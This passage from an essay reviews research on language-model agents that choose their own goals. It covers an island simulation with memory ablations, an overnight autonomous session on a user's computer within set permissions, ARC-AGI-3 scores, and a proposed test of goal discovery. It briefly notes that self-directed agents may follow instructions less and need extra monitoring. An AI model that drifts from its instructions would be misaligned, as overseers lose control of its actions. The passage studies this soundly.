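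Many of these activities had explicit tests of success. One agent placed eight cubes around a monument and tried to hop the whole way round without touching the ground. Another tried to put a cube on each of the island's eleven flat-topped hills in one session. A third recorded a "marathon" of 50 juggling throws, then checked the timing and found that the cube had never left its hand long enough to count as a throw. It cancelled the record, made the test stricter and tried again. This is one of the clearest cases of an agent managing its own goal, since nobody had asked it to juggle and nobody would have objected if it had kept the record.

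### What the agents learned

To test whether the agents had learned anything useful in the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each of the 13 a series of set goals, with an hour for each goal. They compared these agents with 13 new ones that were identical except for their empty memory files.

| Goal | After 30 hours | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five cubes high | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
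| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | About the same | About the same |

The models' weights never changed, so any advantage had to come from the files. To confirm this, the researchers erased specific knowledge from the files and ran the edited agents five times on each goal. When they removed every mention of making cubes with the rock from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, the most that can be built with the cubes the island starts with. Its results on the other goals didn't change.

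Six agents discovered that a cube flies much higher if they throw it while jumping, because the cube keeps the speed of the jump. The designers hadn't known that their simulator allowed this. Without its notes on the technique, one agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to get a cube onto the Spire.

The files also preserved mistakes. One agent had written that it couldn't stack cubes reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted this note. Another agent never recorded how to jump onto a platform, and never stood on one in thirty hours or in the tests that followed.

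These comparisons are good evidence that the agents learned from experience. They don't show that letting the agents choose their own goals helped, because the new agents had no experience of any kind. Thirty hours of assigned exercises might have taught the agents as much or more.

### An overnight session on a real computer

Some agents already choose their own tasks outside simulations. One general-purpose agent, which runs on its user's computer, can start work once the user has been away for more than 30 minutes. If it has no tasks waiting, it can score possible ones on a scale from 1 to 10 for each of four qualities:

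score = 0.3 × breadth + 0.2 × depth + 0.3 × utility + 0.2 × innovation

Breadth is high for types of skill the agent has few of, and depth is high for skills it uses often. The agent calculates both from its records, while the language model estimates how useful and how new each task would be. For example, a task that scores 8 for breadth, 2 for depth, 7 for utility and 5 for innovation has a weighted total of 2.4 + 0.4 + 2.1 + 1.0 = 5.9.

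The system then compares its predictions with how often the user needs each skill. If a task scored above 8 but the user needed the resulting skill fewer than three times in 30 days, the system takes 10% off the weight of the quality that contributed most to the score. OMNI has no such check because it relies on the model's judgment of what is interesting. The developers don't yet have enough long-term data to know whether these adjustments work.

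During one night, the agent worked through more than 15 rounds without instructions. It found a stock-trading program holding 939 network ports open at three in the morning. It wrote three small programs to monitor the computer, summarized some technology websites, and found two known security flaws in an installed software package. It also found inconsistent names among its own history files and fixed them.

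Its developers let it choose to inspect things, write reports, create tools or carry out reversible maintenance, but not to publish anything, pay for anything or make destructive changes to the system. It also drew on built-in routines for patrolling the computer and improving itself, so the goal of checking the open ports was not entirely its own idea. The file names are a better example of goal discovery, because the agent found a specific irregularity and made fixing it a goal. The developers picked this session from more than 500 to illustrate what the agent can do, so it is weak evidence of what the agent does on a typical night.

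Cloos and colleagues also recommend extra monitoring for agents that set their own goals, since these agents may be less likely to follow instructions. They suggest giving such agents places to play where mistakes do no harm.

### Do the goals come from what the agent sees?

A language-model agent could produce a varied list of activities without paying much attention to its surroundings, since bowling, hearts and butterflies are all common in human writing. One agent on the island spent several hours laying out constellations, including Orion and the Big Dipper, which nothing on the island would have suggested.

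Cloos and colleagues reply that memorized examples can't fully explain the behaviour, because the agents were in a world they had never seen and learned things there that helped them later. This argument is convincing about how the agents pursued their goals, but less so about where the goals came from. No training text could have mentioned that the rock makes cubes on this island. But "build a tower" and "climb to the highest point" would occur to almost anyone who read a list of what was there, and the name "Spire" may have helped.

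In other cases, an observation clearly did affect what the agent did next. An agent that had noted it couldn't place the rock later tried from a different height and succeeded. It then took the rock up a hill as a step towards the Spire, which it had failed to reach an hour earlier. When a throw went unusually far, an agent guessed that the cube had kept the speed of the agent's jump. It then tested its prediction that a throw on the way down would fall short. These goals are a lot like "lamp lit", in that something unexpected happened and the agent set out to make it happen again.

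The distinction isn't sharp. A person who rolls an orange at some bottles on a kitchen table is also borrowing the idea of bowling, but the bottles still prompted it. It makes more sense to ask how much an agent's goals would have changed if it had observed something different. The divergence among the 13 agents doesn't show this, because language models generate text partly at random, and agents that ignored the island completely would have diverged too.

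Several experiments would help:

- Before the agent acts, give the model the instructions and the list of objects, and ask for a hundred things that it might do. If the agent's later goals are nearly all on the list, its observations added little.
- Change the names. If agents climb the Spire but ignore an identical hill called "platform 14", they are responding to the word.
- Change how the world works without changing its description. In half the runs, for example, the rock would no longer make cubes.
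- Erase an event from the agent's memory and see whether it still returns to the goal that followed. Cloos and colleagues have already done this with techniques, so it would be easy to do with goals.

Neither study put people in the same situation, so we can't tell whether a person would have chosen differently. To find out, researchers could start by running existing experiments on people with language-model agents. For instance, an agent could explore the simulated bedroom in which participants made up games, and researchers could translate its games into the same kind of program and count how many structures match those in people's games. In the experiment with potions, they could check whether an agent also prefers recipes it is close to solving.

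### Games with a hidden way to win

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, has far more data comparing people with AI systems. Its games are also much better controlled than an island. Each one shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and nothing changes until the player acts. The player has up to five keys and an undo key, and can sometimes click on a cell.

The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so that players can't guess the aim from a picture of a key or a green light. *ARC-AGI-3* also describes a check for luck, under which random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The exception is the first level of each game, which is deliberately easy and shows how the game works. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, with little overlap in how they work.

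To set a human standard, the ARC Prize Foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The claim that people can solve every game refers to this threshold and doesn't mean that everyone can solve them.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the foundation takes a roughly middling count, h, from the people who completed it. An AI system that completes the level in a actions gets

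score = (h/a)²

up to a cap slightly above the human level. If the human count is 20, a system that takes 40 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores 0. By this measure, most people would fall well short of 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) put the average human tester at an estimated 48% on the public games.

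Scores rose very quickly:

| Date (2026) | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Grok 4.20 | Standard | 0.1% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | Standard | 0.2% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Standard | 0.4% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's memory features | 99.9% |
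| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider's memory features | 100% |

The memory features have a large effect on scores. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found that the standard set-up threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn. When the set-up kept the model's reasoning and summarized older material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

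The same thing happened with GPT-6 Astra. In the standard set-up, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it did. With the memory features, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. This makes sense if the main difficulty is finding out the goal of the game. A player might suspect that the red cells have to line up, try it and find that nothing happens. The player must still remember that result 50 moves later.

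ARC Prize also reported that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Those figures come from a run that used the memory features and scored 98.6%. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games.

Smaller systems have made progress as well. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 competition on these games with 72.56%, and every winning entry can run without an internet connection. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another entry, which used an open model on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. (The final ranking used private games.)

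Frieder's agents made a few moves to test a hypothesis about a game's rules, then recorded in files which rules they had confirmed and which they had rejected. They had no learned strategy for exploring, and the system didn't train on the test games.

### Why this is goal inference

An agent that plays these games well has worked out their goals from observation, without being told them. This answers the doubt that the agents on the island were only repeating themes from their training, since an agent can't get through a hundred unfamiliar games that way. But the agent is still inferring goals that a developer wrote.

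In the standard set-up, the prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." This implies that a winning condition exists and that the model should look for it. The model also receives the current level number. When that number goes up, the model has just met the condition and can review what it did. Because the first level is easy, the model can get this feedback early.

In the house, this would be like the residents secretly deciding that the day's work was over once the lamp was lit and the study door was open, with a bell that rang whenever both were true. It would be clever of a robot to try things until the bell rang and then work out why, but the robot would have no reason to light the lamp in a house without a bell.

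In its report on GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. It is now considering how to test for open-ended innovation.

### What a test of goal discovery would measure

A test of goal discovery would have to score how an agent arrived at its goals and what it did with them, whatever the goals were. If a developer instead lists the goals that deserve credit, however long the list, an agent can do well by guessing what the developer had in mind, which is goal inference.

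Suppose researchers build 40 houses that look the same. In 20 of them, the lever lights the lamp. In the other 20, it does nothing. In all 40, the cat climbs onto the piano from time to time. A language-model agent controls the robot in each house, and nobody gives it a task. The researchers could then measure five things:

1. Whether the agent commits itself. It should state a condition and a test before it tries to meet them, and a separate program should apply that test afterwards. Otherwise an agent could call anything that happened a success.
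2. Whether the goal was there already. The researchers would ask the same model for likely goals before it saw the house in action, and give less credit for anything on that list.
3. Whether the observation made a difference. If 13 agents adopt some goal involving the lamp in the houses with a working lever, and 3 do in the others, the lever accounts for about 10 of the 13.
4. Whether the agent is selective. It should mostly ignore the cat, which it can't control, and move on from the lamp once lighting it has become routine, while keeping the ability to do it again.
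5. Whether choosing helped. After some days, every agent would get the same set of new tasks.

The last comparison needs a group that the island study didn't have, in which each agent spends just as long in an identical house but practises goals that another agent chose. If the agents that chose their own goals do no better on the new tasks, the benefit comes from the practice rather than from choosing the goals.

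An agent could do well on some of these measures and badly on others. The agent that drew a new figure every hour would easily pass the first, since it knew what it was trying to draw. It would probably fail the third, because it chose its figures by looking at its own list and not at the island.

The choice of judge also matters. Cloos and colleagues used a language model to label what their agents did and to rate how playful it was, with examples of ordinary human play for comparison. This is practical when there are hundreds of hours of transcripts to read. But when judging whether a goal was worth having, a model trained on much the same text as the agent will tend to rate as interesting the same things the agent pursues. A program can check whether a lamp is on, and a later task can show whether a skill was useful. For other judgments of a goal's worth, researchers would need to ask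 people, preferably ones who don't know which goals came from an agent.
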